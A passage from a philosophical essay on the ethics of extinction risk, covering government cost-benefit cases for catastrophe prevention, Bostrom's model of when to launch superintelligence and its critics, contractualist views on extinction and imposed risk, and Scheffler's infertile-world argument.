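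Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, apply this method to programmes that the US government could fund. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and they take most of their risk estimates from Toby Ord. Over the next century, these are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 17 per cent. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85 per cent per decade. Since such an event would kill at least five people in nine, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one during the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

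These inputs are less reliable than the calculation makes them look. Ord's figures for AI and pandemics are estimates of existential risk, so they include outcomes that leave most people alive. Even if Ord is right, 10 per cent may therefore be too high an estimate of the chance that AI will kill five billion people. The pandemic figure is too low for this purpose, because it excludes pandemics that kill five billion people but leave enough survivors to recover.

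The programmes would cost about $320 billion over ten years, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion.

| Programme | Ten-year cost |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other pandemic measures in the 2023 federal budget plan | $176 billion |
| Monitoring water and wastewater for new pathogens | $122 billion |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |
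| Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |

They assume that all this would lower the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At the lowest official value of a statistical life, $7 million, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They also assume that the government pays all the costs at once and gets the whole benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7 per cent a year, the highest official rate, the benefit falls to $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share is worth $517 billion, still more than the programmes cost.

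The benefits are far greater under less cautious assumptions. If the programmes lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, then with the central value of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are worth $8 trillion, twenty times the costs.

The case depends on how well the programmes would work. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of possible worlds that fit the present evidence, and judge that the programmes would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They do not add up the effects of the individual programmes. Their estimate seems reasonable, since a cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove only about a twentieth of the estimated risk. On their cautious figures, the programmes would break even at about 0.06 points. A cut of 0.5 points would remove more than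 a quarter of the estimated risk, which is a lot to expect when about 3 per cent of the budget goes to AI and AI accounts for more than half of that risk.

The pandemic programmes can also be justified without guesses about unprecedented disasters. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the programmes cost.

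### What longtermism would add

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they think governments should not base their policy on it. If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, a government should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never leave, or pay scientists large salaries not to work on anything slightly dangerous. Voters would not accept such policies, and Shulman and Thornley think it would also be wrong to impose them.

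They argue that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. The best ways of protecting the far future, such as AI safety research and early detection of new diseases, also save present lives cheaply, so a government that counted only present lives would fund them anyway. Further spending would then achieve less and less, partly because safety measures overlap. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people this decade, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a combined risk of 1 per cent. Safer laboratories might halve the chance of an outbreak, and better monitoring might halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but the second to be adopted would remove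 only a quarter of a point.

This argument is persuasive while governments spend so little, but Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much risk would remain under each policy. They also describe a difference in priorities. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at only 0.1 per cent. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a very good way to save present lives but, leaving aside its indirect effects, a much less effective way to protect the far future.

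The difference is clearest for refuges, in which a few people could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. If a refuge has a 1 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people who would otherwise die, it saves 100 lives in expectation, worth $1 billion at $10 million each. A government that counts only present lives should pay no more than that for the refuge, even if those 10,000 people could repopulate the Earth.

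Shulman and Thornley would close part of this gap by counting what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to protect the long-term future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects. Policy would then give future generations as much weight as living people want it to. Longtermists could try to persuade people to give more, but should accept whatever limit the public sets.

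### Comparison with health charities

A government can compare extinction prevention with road safety, but for charitable donors the alternatives include the best health charities. This is a much harder test, because these charities can save a life for a few thousand dollars. In a forum post called *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, the forecaster Eli Lifland made rough estimates that gave future people no weight. He put the cost of preventing an existential catastrophe at $375 per life saved through work on AI and $1,000 through work on biological risks. He put the cost of improving animal welfare at $450 per equivalent human life.

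Lifland concluded that the options were about equally good, and that anyone who wanted to strongly prioritize existential risk would probably need to care about future people. Otherwise, the case for doing so would depend on disputable claims about how easily people can reduce the risk and how much animals matter. He also gave a range of $125 to $1,250 per life for preventing existential risks in general. This range comes from a proposal that funders should pay between $100 million and $1 billion to lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points, which would save 800,000 people. It is a threshold for deciding what to fund, and does not show that any existing project meets it.

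Later projects will probably be less cost-effective than the first ones. Suppose that health charities can save a life for $5,000, and that the first cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of extinction costs $1 billion. Each life saved by that cut costs $125, so extinction prevention is forty times as cost-effective. If a second cut of the same size costs $10 billion, each life costs $1,250, which is still better than the health charities. If a third costs $100 billion, each life costs $12,500, so a donor who counts only people now alive should give to the health charities instead, though one who also counts 10¹⁶ future lives should keep funding extinction prevention.

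The US government should keep spending on preventing extinction too, because it values an American life at about two thousand times what it costs the charities to save one. So one can consistently believe both that governments should spend far more on preventing extinction for the sake of their own citizens, and that a donor who wants to save as many living people as possible should, beyond a certain point, buy mosquito nets.

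### When living people could gain from the risk

So far, protecting present lives and preventing extinction have required the same measures, to different degrees. The two aims can conflict if the same technology might either kill everyone or make everyone's life much longer and better. Shulman and Thornley mention in passing that very cautious regulation could deprive living people of new cures for diseases. Several writers on AI have tried to work out how much risk such benefits would justify.

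Aschenbrenner's model builds on the point that richer people should spend more on safety. The economist Charles Jones had already made this point, and his 2016 paper "Life and Growth" argues that it can therefore be best to slow economic growth. His 2024 paper, "The A.I. Dilemma", considers a planner deciding how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more, and the tolerable risk is much greater if AI also reduces mortality.

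A simplified example shows why. Let c be a person's consumption as a multiple of today's level, and suppose a year of life at today's level is worth 6. A year might then be worth 6 + ln c if extra consumption loses value slowly, or 7 − 1/c if it loses value quickly. The table gives the highest one-off risk of immediate death that would be worth taking for various benefits.

| Benefit if all goes well | Value falls slowly | Value falls quickly |
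|---|---|---|
| Ten times richer | 28% | 13% |
| A hundred times richer | 43% | 14% |
| Ten times richer and twice as many years to live | 64% | 57% |

In the right-hand column, a year of life can never be worth more than 7, so no amount of wealth would justify a risk above one in seven. This limit doesn't apply to extra years of life, because each one adds nearly 7. People who are already comfortable may therefore have little reason to risk their lives for greater wealth, but a strong reason to do so for longer lives.

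Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the one-off risk of deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, with the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder found, to his surprise, that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

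### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

In 2003 Bostrom observed that utilitarians who care only about existing people have a reason to hurry. In his 2026 paper he goes much further and asks how long existing people should wait before launching superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He likens the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die unless something changes.

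In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If a launch succeeds, medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, and keep it there. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, an immediate launch increases life expectancy if

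(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so it increases life expectancy unless x is above 97 per cent.

The answer changes when people can wait for safer technology. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now, 1/40, and let m₁ be the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The risk of failure starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. If the launch happens after t years, a person can expect to live for

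(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years. The first part is the time that people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the probability of living until the launch, times the probability that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Unless the risk is low enough at the start for an immediate launch, the best moment comes when it has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Suppose that safety research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, which makes r about 0.105. The best time to launch is then when the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent. At that level, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5 per cent of people would die during the year, and each of them would have had a four-in-five chance of a very long life. The expected loss from waiting would therefore be about equal to the gain. The tables in *Optimal Timing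 for Superintelligence* give the best wait as eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, 9.4 years if it starts at 50 per cent and 13.8 years if it starts at 80 per cent. In each case, the launch would still carry nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everybody, or 1.5 billion expected deaths.

This result depends heavily on the prediction about longevity and on the assumption that a year of life in the distant future matters as much as next year. The next table gives the risk below which launching immediately is better than never launching, with and without a discount of 3 per cent a year on future life.

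| Life expectancy after success | No discount | 3% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |

In Bostrom's later models, people should usually launch sooner if a successful launch would make life better as well as longer. They should be more cautious if each extra year matters less to them the more years they already expect. He also argues that safety research will advance fastest once researchers can study a finished system, so a pause at that stage is worth more than an equally long pause now. His advice, so far as he gives any, is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should develop AGI quickly and then be ready to wait, often for months or a few years, before they deploy it.

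People's interests also differ with how long they expect to live. At the same rate of safety progress, someone who expects to live another five years should want a launch as soon as the risk falls to 65 per cent, while someone who expects another sixty should wait until it reaches 13 per cent. Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and can't wait as long. But a failed launch would also kill the young, who have the most years to lose.

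### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he lists many ways a badly designed pause could do harm. He also left the interests of future generations for later work. Still, his slogan advises moving quickly towards AGI, so readers understandably took it as a recommendation.

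In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's paper measures people's interests only by the length and quality of their lives. Living people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and many want to live in a world they understand. A surgeon would ask what the patient wanted, but in Bostrom's model a planner decides for everyone. Bostrom replied that he had considered concern for relatives. People who want their children to live long have a reason to wait, while people who want to save their elderly parents have a reason to hurry, and he thinks the two may roughly cancel out. This does not address people's wish for the world to continue, which he agreed would need a separate analysis.

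Another critic complained that the premise settles the answer, because if only the present generation matters, and only AI can give it very long lives, then it should obviously take enormous risks with everyone's future. Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he does not believe that only the present generation matters. He thinks this view may be part of a more complicated correct view, and that it is closer to how governments behave than counting all possible future people equally.

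The result matters, although the critic is right about how much it depends on the premise. Anyone who opposes dangerous AI only because it might kill eight billion people has to explain why the eight billion deaths that will happen anyway don't justify the gamble. They could doubt the medical forecast, discount distant years, or hold that killing people is worse than failing to save them. Bostrom's model treats a death caused by AI and a death from old age as equal losses, but most people think a company that kills someone does something worse than one that delays a cure.

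The model also has only two outcomes after a launch, long life or death. A commenter called cousin_it pointed out that AI could leave people worse off than dead, for instance if a powerful few controlled it and kept everyone else in permanent servitude. If such a life were as bad as the successful outcome is good, each percentage point of probability for servitude would cancel one for success. Adding even a 10 per cent chance of servitude to the model would therefore support much more caution.

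When asked why he had not given more attention to ways of extending life without superintelligence, Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer. In the paper, he imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years. They could then spend fifty years making AI safer, and about as many people would die as during a wait of less than ten years under present conditions. Someone who cares about people now alive therefore has a good reason to fund research on ageing, which could reduce deaths without putting everyone at risk.

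### Extinction risk and impatience

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who come to believe the risk of extinction is high will care less about the future, and so will have less incentive to prevent extinction.

In their model, each person faces a yearly risk m of individual death, and everyone shares a yearly risk M of extinction. Selfish people multiply the value of next year's benefits by (1 − M)(1 − m), the probability that they will live to enjoy them. People who care as much about their descendants as about themselves are more patient. If a birth replaces each death, so that the family stays the same size, they multiply by 1 − M, because someone in the family will enjoy the benefits unless humanity goes extinct.

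Suppose that m is 2 per cent. With no risk of extinction, selfish people value a benefit fifty years away at 36 per cent of its full value, and people who care about their families value it in full. If the risk of extinction is 1 per cent a year, these figures fall to 22 and 60 per cent. Both groups therefore have less reason to invest in anything whose benefits are slow to arrive. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this may help explain why humanity spends so little on preventing catastrophes.

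The one exception they allow is that people may still support a measure they believe will lower the risk of extinction. This is a very large exception, since lowering that risk is the purpose of prevention. The model also derives only how much people discount the future and does not include a decision about whether to pay for safety.

Whether a higher extinction risk makes reducing it less valuable to living people depends on the kind of reduction available. Suppose someone has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying from ordinary causes each year. They can expect to live another 37 years if the risk of extinction is 0.2 per cent a year, but only 22 years if it is 2 per cent. Lowering this year's extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points adds about two weeks to their life expectancy in the safer world and eight days in the more dangerous one, as Growiec and Prettner's argument would suggest. But halving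 this year's risk adds two weeks in the safer world and 81 days in the more dangerous one. If a greater danger is easier to reduce, living people have more reason to prevent it. The paradox is a more serious problem for projects such as basic research or better institutions, which may take decades to make anyone safer.

### The three test situations

In the *sudden death* case, people with an average of 40 years left lose about 320 billion years of life in total, and the present-lives case counts no other loss. The present-lives case may still permit a considerable risk of sudden death if the likely alternative is a much longer life for the same people.

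In the *99 or 100 per cent* case, the extra 80 million deaths make extinction only about 1 per cent worse than a disaster that leaves 80 million survivors. A government that counted only the deaths of people now alive should pay about 1 per cent more to prevent extinction. If the disaster with survivors were even slightly more likely, the government should give priority to preventing that disaster.

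In *universal childlessness* there are no early deaths to prevent. If people would be better off without children, as in Glover's example of the pill, letting the species end is even the better choice when only their welfare counts. Someone who cares only about living people can object only if those people would themselves lose something by having no successors.

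## Contractualism and the question of who is wronged

Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence adds up expected years of life, no matter who gains or loses them. A contractualist asks instead whether those who launch it could justify doing so to each person affected. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out this theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his account, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject on personal grounds.

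Whether someone can reasonably reject a principle depends on the alternatives. If one principle would take up an hour of Ann's week, and every other principle would cause someone else to lose a leg, Ann has an objection to the first principle but cannot reasonably reject it.

*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) explains that Scanlon limits the objections people can make to a principle in two ways. Nobody can reject a principle merely because following it would make the world worse from an impartial point of view. And each person must object on their own behalf, without pooling complaints with others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry illustrates the second limit with an example from Parfit. One patient faces 100 days of pain, many others face 10 days each, and a doctor can treat either the one or the others. A utilitarian would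 treat the others if there were more than ten of them. A contractualist would compare 100 days with 10 and treat the one patient, even if there were a million others.

Parfit thought that contractualism's ban on adding up different people's claims led to false conclusions in other cases. Suppose that everyone faces 100 days of pain, and a doctor can either spare one person all of it or spare everyone, including that person, 10 days. Comparing people one by one seems to favour the single patient, even against a million others. Some contractualists accept this result, and some would relax the ban. Those who keep it cannot argue that extinction is especially wrong because so many future lives are at stake.

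### Four reasons against extinction

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies Scanlon's test to extinction in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, it would end rational life and civilisation, it would cause existing people pain or death, and it would traumatise them psychologically. She concludes that only the harms to existing people count.

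Her argument about the unborn starts from the idea that wronging people means failing to take their interests into account. Suppose a principle allows a couple not to have a child. If they follow it, the child never exists and never bears any burden, so there is nobody they owe a justification to. Following the philosopher Rivka Weinberg, she adds that existence is a precondition for having interests, rather than an interest itself.

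The loss of civilisation fails for a different reason: it is impersonal. Living people can object if the loss would hurt them, as it might hurt a composer to know that nobody will ever hear her work again, but their complaint is then about psychological harm. Scanlon's theory covers only what people owe one another, so it leaves open whether the worth of civilisation is a reason of another kind.

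Pain and early death are the clearest grounds for rejecting a principle. Anyone a plague would kill can object to a principle that lets people release it, and hardly anyone would bear a comparable burden if releasing it were forbidden. Dread and despair are personal harms too. People who learn that the world will end next month may suffer terribly from them, but people who die without warning will not. If an asteroid that nobody could have stopped killed everyone, that would be terrible, but no one would have acted wrongly.

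### Making everyone infertile

Suppose someone releases a virus that makes everyone permanently infertile without causing pain, early death or any other symptoms. On Scanlon's test, whether this is wrong depends largely on whether people agreed to it.

If the agent acts without asking anyone, a woman of 25 who hopes for children loses one of the things she wants most. A man who never wanted children can also object, because someone else has altered his body and made one of the most important decisions of his life for him. Contractualists can count this objection even if he feels no distress, since personal reasons include how a principle treats people as well as how it affects their welfare. An eight-year-old has a further complaint, because she will grow old with no younger people to look after her.

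Keeping the virus secret would not make it easier to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses officials who must remove hazardous waste from a city. If they warn the public, some people will come to look and injure themselves, so secrecy would cause fewer injuries. Contractualists still favour the warning, because people have good reason not to want officials to hide important information from them. Secrecy about the virus would likewise spare people grief for a few years, but it would deny them any chance to object or to store eggs and sperm.

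Now suppose the agent instead gives a sterilising pill only to adults who understand what it does and ask for it. These adults have no complaint against the agent. If 99 per cent of adults take the pill, the agent still may not sterilise the others, whose objections are as strong as before. The agent would also have to wait for children to grow up and decide for themselves. But if everyone eventually takes the pill, humanity dies out and the agent has wronged nobody.

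People who refuse the pill will still live in a shrinking society, and perhaps die without care, because so many others take it. They could therefore object to any principle that lets people stop having children. But the alternative is to force some people to become parents, which is usually a heavier burden. If the last generation would starve without younger workers, the comparison is much less clear. So a contractualist cannot conclude that voluntary extinction is always permissible.

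The wrong done by releasing the virus without consent is therefore a wrong to the living. Each victim's complaint would be nearly the same if the agent had sterilised a single town and humanity had carried on. Extinction adds only the grief and hardship that living people suffer because no one will follow them. Anyone who thinks sterilising all of humanity is a different kind of crime from sterilising a town will want a further explanation.

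### Whether possible people have claims

Beard and Kaczmarek broadly agree with Finneron-Burns that extinction would wrong people now alive, but they deny that contractualists must ignore the people whom extinction would prevent from existing.

One way to include such people is to treat never existing as equivalent to a life that is neither good nor bad, which would make it worse for someone than a happy life. Beard and Kaczmarek reject this because almost every policy affects who meets whom and when they conceive children, and therefore which people are born. Some possible person would have a strong complaint against nearly every principle, so hardly any principle would survive.

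They rely instead on a distinction in Parfit's last paper, published posthumously in 2017. Parfit argued that existing can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. His Wide Person-Affecting Principle holds that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less. By this principle, an empty world is in one way worse than a world of happy people, even though it is worse for nobody.

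Beard and Kaczmarek apply this idea to Scanlon's test. They argue that a woman who exists and has a happy life has reason to object to a principle that would have prevented her existence, because it would have failed to do what was good for her. They also point out that someone whose life would be miserable clearly has an interest in not being created. Interests can therefore depend on what a life would be like, even if existence itself is not an interest.

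Finneron-Burns can reply that a miserable person would exist and could complain, whereas a happy person who was never created could not. Roberts made a similar point against McMahan. Beard and Kaczmarek think this reply begs the question, but their own assumption that we can wrong people who never exist by failing to benefit them is just as controversial. They admit that their arguments would not force a contractualist to change her view, and claim only that contractualists are free to give possible people some weight.

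Parfit was trying to solve the non-identity problem, which arises when an act determines who will exist and so may harm no one in particular. In one of his examples, Mary can have a child in winter or in summer. Because of a rare condition, a child born in winter would have serious ailments but a life worth living. A child born in summer would be healthy, but a different child. Mary chooses winter to avoid being heavily pregnant in hot weather. This seems wrong, but the winter child would not otherwise have existed, and the summer child never exists.

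The problem also applies to whole societies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, a responsible environmental policy would probably not benefit the people who would have lived under a reckless one, because different people would exist instead.

Parfit's wide principle implies that Mary's choice is worse in one way, because the summer child would have benefited more from existing than the winter child does. Other contractualists argue that Mary fails to respect her future child, whoever that turns out to be. Finneron-Burns argues in her doctoral thesis, *What we owe to future people*, that contractualism can include future people and avoid the non-identity problem.

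Extinction is harder for contractualism than Mary's case. The appeal to "her future child" works because a child will exist. If everyone becomes infertile, there will be no future child to receive a justification. A contractualist might therefore condemn people for leaving their descendants a poisoned planet but find that they wrong no future person by leaving no descendants.

Johann Frick, another contractualist, thinks that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. Beard and Kaczmarek object that any large population will include some people whose lives are miserable. If bad lives count against creating a population and good lives don't count in its favour, a new generation makes the world worse even when nearly everyone in it is happy.

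The same difficulty arises for Scanlon's test. A person born into constant agony can object to the principle that allowed their parents to have them, but on Finneron-Burns's view nobody can object to never having been born, even if their life would have been happy. A contractualist can defend having children by answering that parents want them and that the risk of such misery is small. It would still be strange if the children's likely happiness did nothing to justify having them.

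### Whether people would have to have children

If possible people can object to not being created, couples who choose not to have children may seem to wrong them. Finneron-Burns suggests in a footnote that if existence is a large enough good, almost everything people do would be wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that the claims of people who will exist anyway are stronger than claims to exist and can take priority over them, though they do not say how much stronger.

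Whether a couple must have a child can depend on how much we discount the years of people who need not exist. Suppose that having an unwanted child would be as bad for a couple as losing five good years, and that the child would have 80 good years. If the child's years count for a tenth as much as the couple's, the child's claim is worth eight years and the couple must have the child. If they count for a twentieth as much, the claim is worth four years and the couple need not. But even at that rate, a couple for whom parenthood would be only as bad as losing three years would have to have the child.

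To avoid such duties altogether, Beard and Kaczmarek would need either a much stricter priority, under which any serious burden on a living person outweighs someone else's claim to exist, or a special claim for people to decide for themselves whether to become parents. They note that many people think nobody should ever have to have children against their will. Either approach protects parents, but possible people's claims would then rarely change what anyone ought to do.

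The number of possible people would not make much difference either. If one possible child's claim is too weak to oblige a couple to become parents, the claims of 10¹⁶ possible people are also too weak, because claims cannot be pooled. Beard and Kaczmarek's reply may give contractualists another reason to condemn the virus, but it does not lead to Bostrom's conclusion about the overwhelming importance of the future. Curran likewise argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism.

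### Risking everyone's life

Ordinary duties to the living are enough to forbid most ways of risking extinction. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a drawbridge just as the bridge begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. For a passenger with 40 years left to live, the expected loss is almost five months. The family would refuse, and we can explain why without any view about future generations.

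The driver at least asks permission. Just before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Häggström remarked that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking. Häggström has some sympathy with longtermism but now considers it an impractical detour in arguments about AI, because people already alive are in danger. He puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages. Many people would dispute that estimate, but he thinks AI companies should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system.

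Very small risks are harder for contractualists. Even careful drivers impose a tiny risk of death on other people. Suppose one of them kills a pedestrian called Bob. If Bob's death gave him a decisive objection to any principle that permits driving, similar objections would rule out almost every useful activity. Most contractualists, now including Scanlon, therefore assess risks at least partly in advance, before anyone knows who will die. At that point, Bob has a tiny chance of being killed and will almost certainly benefit from living in a society where people can drive.

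The same reasoning might permit a small risk of extinction. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes that figure very seriously, but he will not condemn the risk on that basis alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses is so controversial. A contractualist who assesses the risk in advance considers each person's expected loss separately instead of adding up the losses of eight billion people. Someone with 40 years left to live loses an expected 21 minutes, and a useful technology might easily be worth more than that to them.

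But some people would bear the risk and get nothing in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern technology but lives under a flight path, where falling debris might kill him. One answer is that Jeb benefits from a general principle that lets people live as they choose, even if this imposes small risks on others. This answer is weaker when the risk is extinction, because Jeb could have nearly all the same freedom under a principle that allowed people to impose small local risks but not to endanger everyone.

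Risks also add up when a principle permits many people to take them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that a 2 per cent chance of extinction would not be a good enough reason to halt AI development. Häggström warns against applying that threshold to each new system separately. If each release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them. A principle that let every company take that risk would be much harder to justify than one that allowed a single release.

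Requiring everyone's consent would solve the problem of imposed risk, but it would also give each person a veto over any project that affected them. Häggström thinks this would halt technological progress. He proposes collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. That would be much fairer than leaving the decision to a company. Still, a majority vote does not by itself make a dangerous gamble justifiable to those who voted against it, and voters in one country cannot consent for people elsewhere.

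Contractualists do not have to reject Bostrom's gamble. If a successful launch would give people another 1,400 years, many of them might accept a high risk of dying, and those close to death would have a serious objection to waiting. But someone content with 40 more years could reasonably refuse to risk them. Scanlon also allows for principles on which saving some people does not justify killing others, so he can treat a death caused by a launch differently from one a launch would have prevented.

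Contractualists have weaker grounds for spending money to reduce the risk of extinction. Scanlon accepts a duty to prevent something very bad from happening to someone when the sacrifice would be slight or moderate. If a government could deflect an approaching asteroid at modest cost, failing to do so would wrong the people it killed. The duty is weaker when the spending would reduce the risk by only a tiny amount.

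The forum post *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, whose title refers to the Against Malaria Foundation, describes a version of contractualism that compares people's claims one by one. The strength of each claim depends largely on how much that person can expect to gain. Suppose a donor can either lower the risk of extinction by one in a million or give a sick child a one-in-ten chance of living another 60 years. The first option would save 8,000 lives in expectation, but each person's expected gain would be only about 21 minutes of life. The child's would be six years, so on this view the donor should help the child. Many people will regard this conclusion as a strong objection to comparing claims one by one.

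Government programmes of the kind Shulman and Thornley propose largely avoid this conflict, because the people who pay for them also benefit. Spending $400 billion would cost about $1,200 per American and, on their cautious estimate, add roughly eight days to the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left.

### The three test situations

In the *sudden death* case, a person who kills everyone wrongs eight billion people, each of whom loses the rest of their life. The victims have no complaint about suffering or dread, but their complaint about being killed is as strong as any that Scanlon's test allows.

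In the *99 or 100 per cent* case, each victim has the same complaint whether or not anyone survives. Contractualists can still explain why it is better to prevent the larger catastrophe. If a lifeguard can save either five swimmers on one rock or one on another, the lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and the claims of the other four favour saving the five. Similarly, no opposing claims balance those of the 80 million people who would die only in the larger catastrophe. The smaller catastrophe might nevertheless wrong more people in total, because its survivors' descendants would grow up in a ruined world. If contractualists let these descendants complain about this despite the non-identity problem, they could eventually far outnumber the 80 million. Extinction leaves no descendants to complain, though on Beard and Kaczmarek's view the people it prevents from existing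 may have weaker complaints.

Finneron-Burns holds that if everyone chose not to have children, the choice would wrong nobody, because it would harm no existing person. Beard and Kaczmarek hold that the people who might have existed may have an objection, but that if it is too weak to oblige any one couple to have a child, it is too weak to make it wrong for everyone to remain childless. Most contractualists would therefore have to deny Sidgwick's claim that a universal choice not to have children is a crime.

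## Scheffler's infertile world: what living people would lose

Finneron-Burns's verdict that universal childlessness would wrong nobody is less obvious if people would lose a great deal by being the last generation. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012), in his lectures *The Afterlife*, argues that they would, because much of what people value in their own lives would seem pointless if they knew that nobody would follow them. By "afterlife" Scheffler means only that other people go on living after one's own death. He doesn't believe in life after death, and he is mainly describing people who don't either. The lectures became his 2013 book *Death and the Afterlife*, with responses by Susan Wolf, Harry Frankfurt, Seana Shiffrin and Niko Kolodny.

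### The asteroid and the infertile world

Suppose you knew that you would live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks that hardly anyone would be indifferent just because the asteroid would not shorten their life and they would never see it hit. He concludes that people care about more than their own experiences. He also thinks that few people would weigh the joy the asteroid would prevent against the misery before deciding whether it was bad news. They would be dismayed immediately, because valuing something normally includes wanting it to last.

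However, the asteroid would also kill everyone you love who was still alive, which might explain all of the dismay. In Scheffler's second case, nobody dies early, so any distress must have some other source. The case comes from P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. James imagines a population sinking into boredom and despair. Even sex loses its appeal, and the government opens pornography shops to keep people interested in case fertility returns.

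Scheffler doesn't insist on these details. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. He contrasts this with how calmly people accept that everyone now alive will soon be dead. The infertile world differs only in that no new people are born, yet it would be a catastrophe. He concludes that, in one respect, the existence of unborn strangers matters more to people than their own survival, because they can go on valuing things knowing that they will die, but not knowing that no one will come after them.

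A simpler explanation is that people in the novel are only suffering from shock, since they expected humanity to continue and then learned that it would not. Scheffler replies that people who had always known they would be the last might never gain any confidence in their activities. Another explanation is that the young would have nobody to look after them in old age, as Benatar concedes about the last generation. Scheffler asks us to imagine that robots will provide the care, and finds it incredible that people would then face the end calmly. His reply about old age is stronger than his reply about shock, which only answers one guess with another.

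### Cancer research and music

Cancer research depends on successors because a cure may be a long way off and most of its value lies in the suffering it would prevent over many generations. Researchers happily work towards cures they don't expect to live to see, but they would have much less reason to do so if nobody else would see them either. In the infertile world, research would lose its purpose entirely only if its benefits would come after the last people had died. A treatment that was ready in ten years could still help most of the people then alive, and an ageing population would have a great deal of cancer.

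The same is true of much engineering, political reform and environmental protection. Other activities need successors for different reasons. Novelists usually hope for readers, and people who maintain a language or a religious tradition want somebody to inherit it.

It is less clear that enjoying music depends on there being future generations, because a concert gives its pleasure the same evening. But James's narrator still tries to enjoy music, books and wine, and seldom does. Scheffler suggests that people may think of a good life, including its pleasures, as one life in a continuing series of generations. If so, we can't assume that music would mean the same to people who knew the series was about to end. He suggests this tentatively and expects individuals to differ.

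Reviewing Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* in Boston Review, the philosopher Mark Johnston replies that the joy of music, food, conversation or making love needs no future to justify it. This seems right about listening to music but less convincing about musical life as a whole, much of which consists of composing, teaching and founding orchestras. A piano teacher in the infertile world, for example, would soon run out of pupils.

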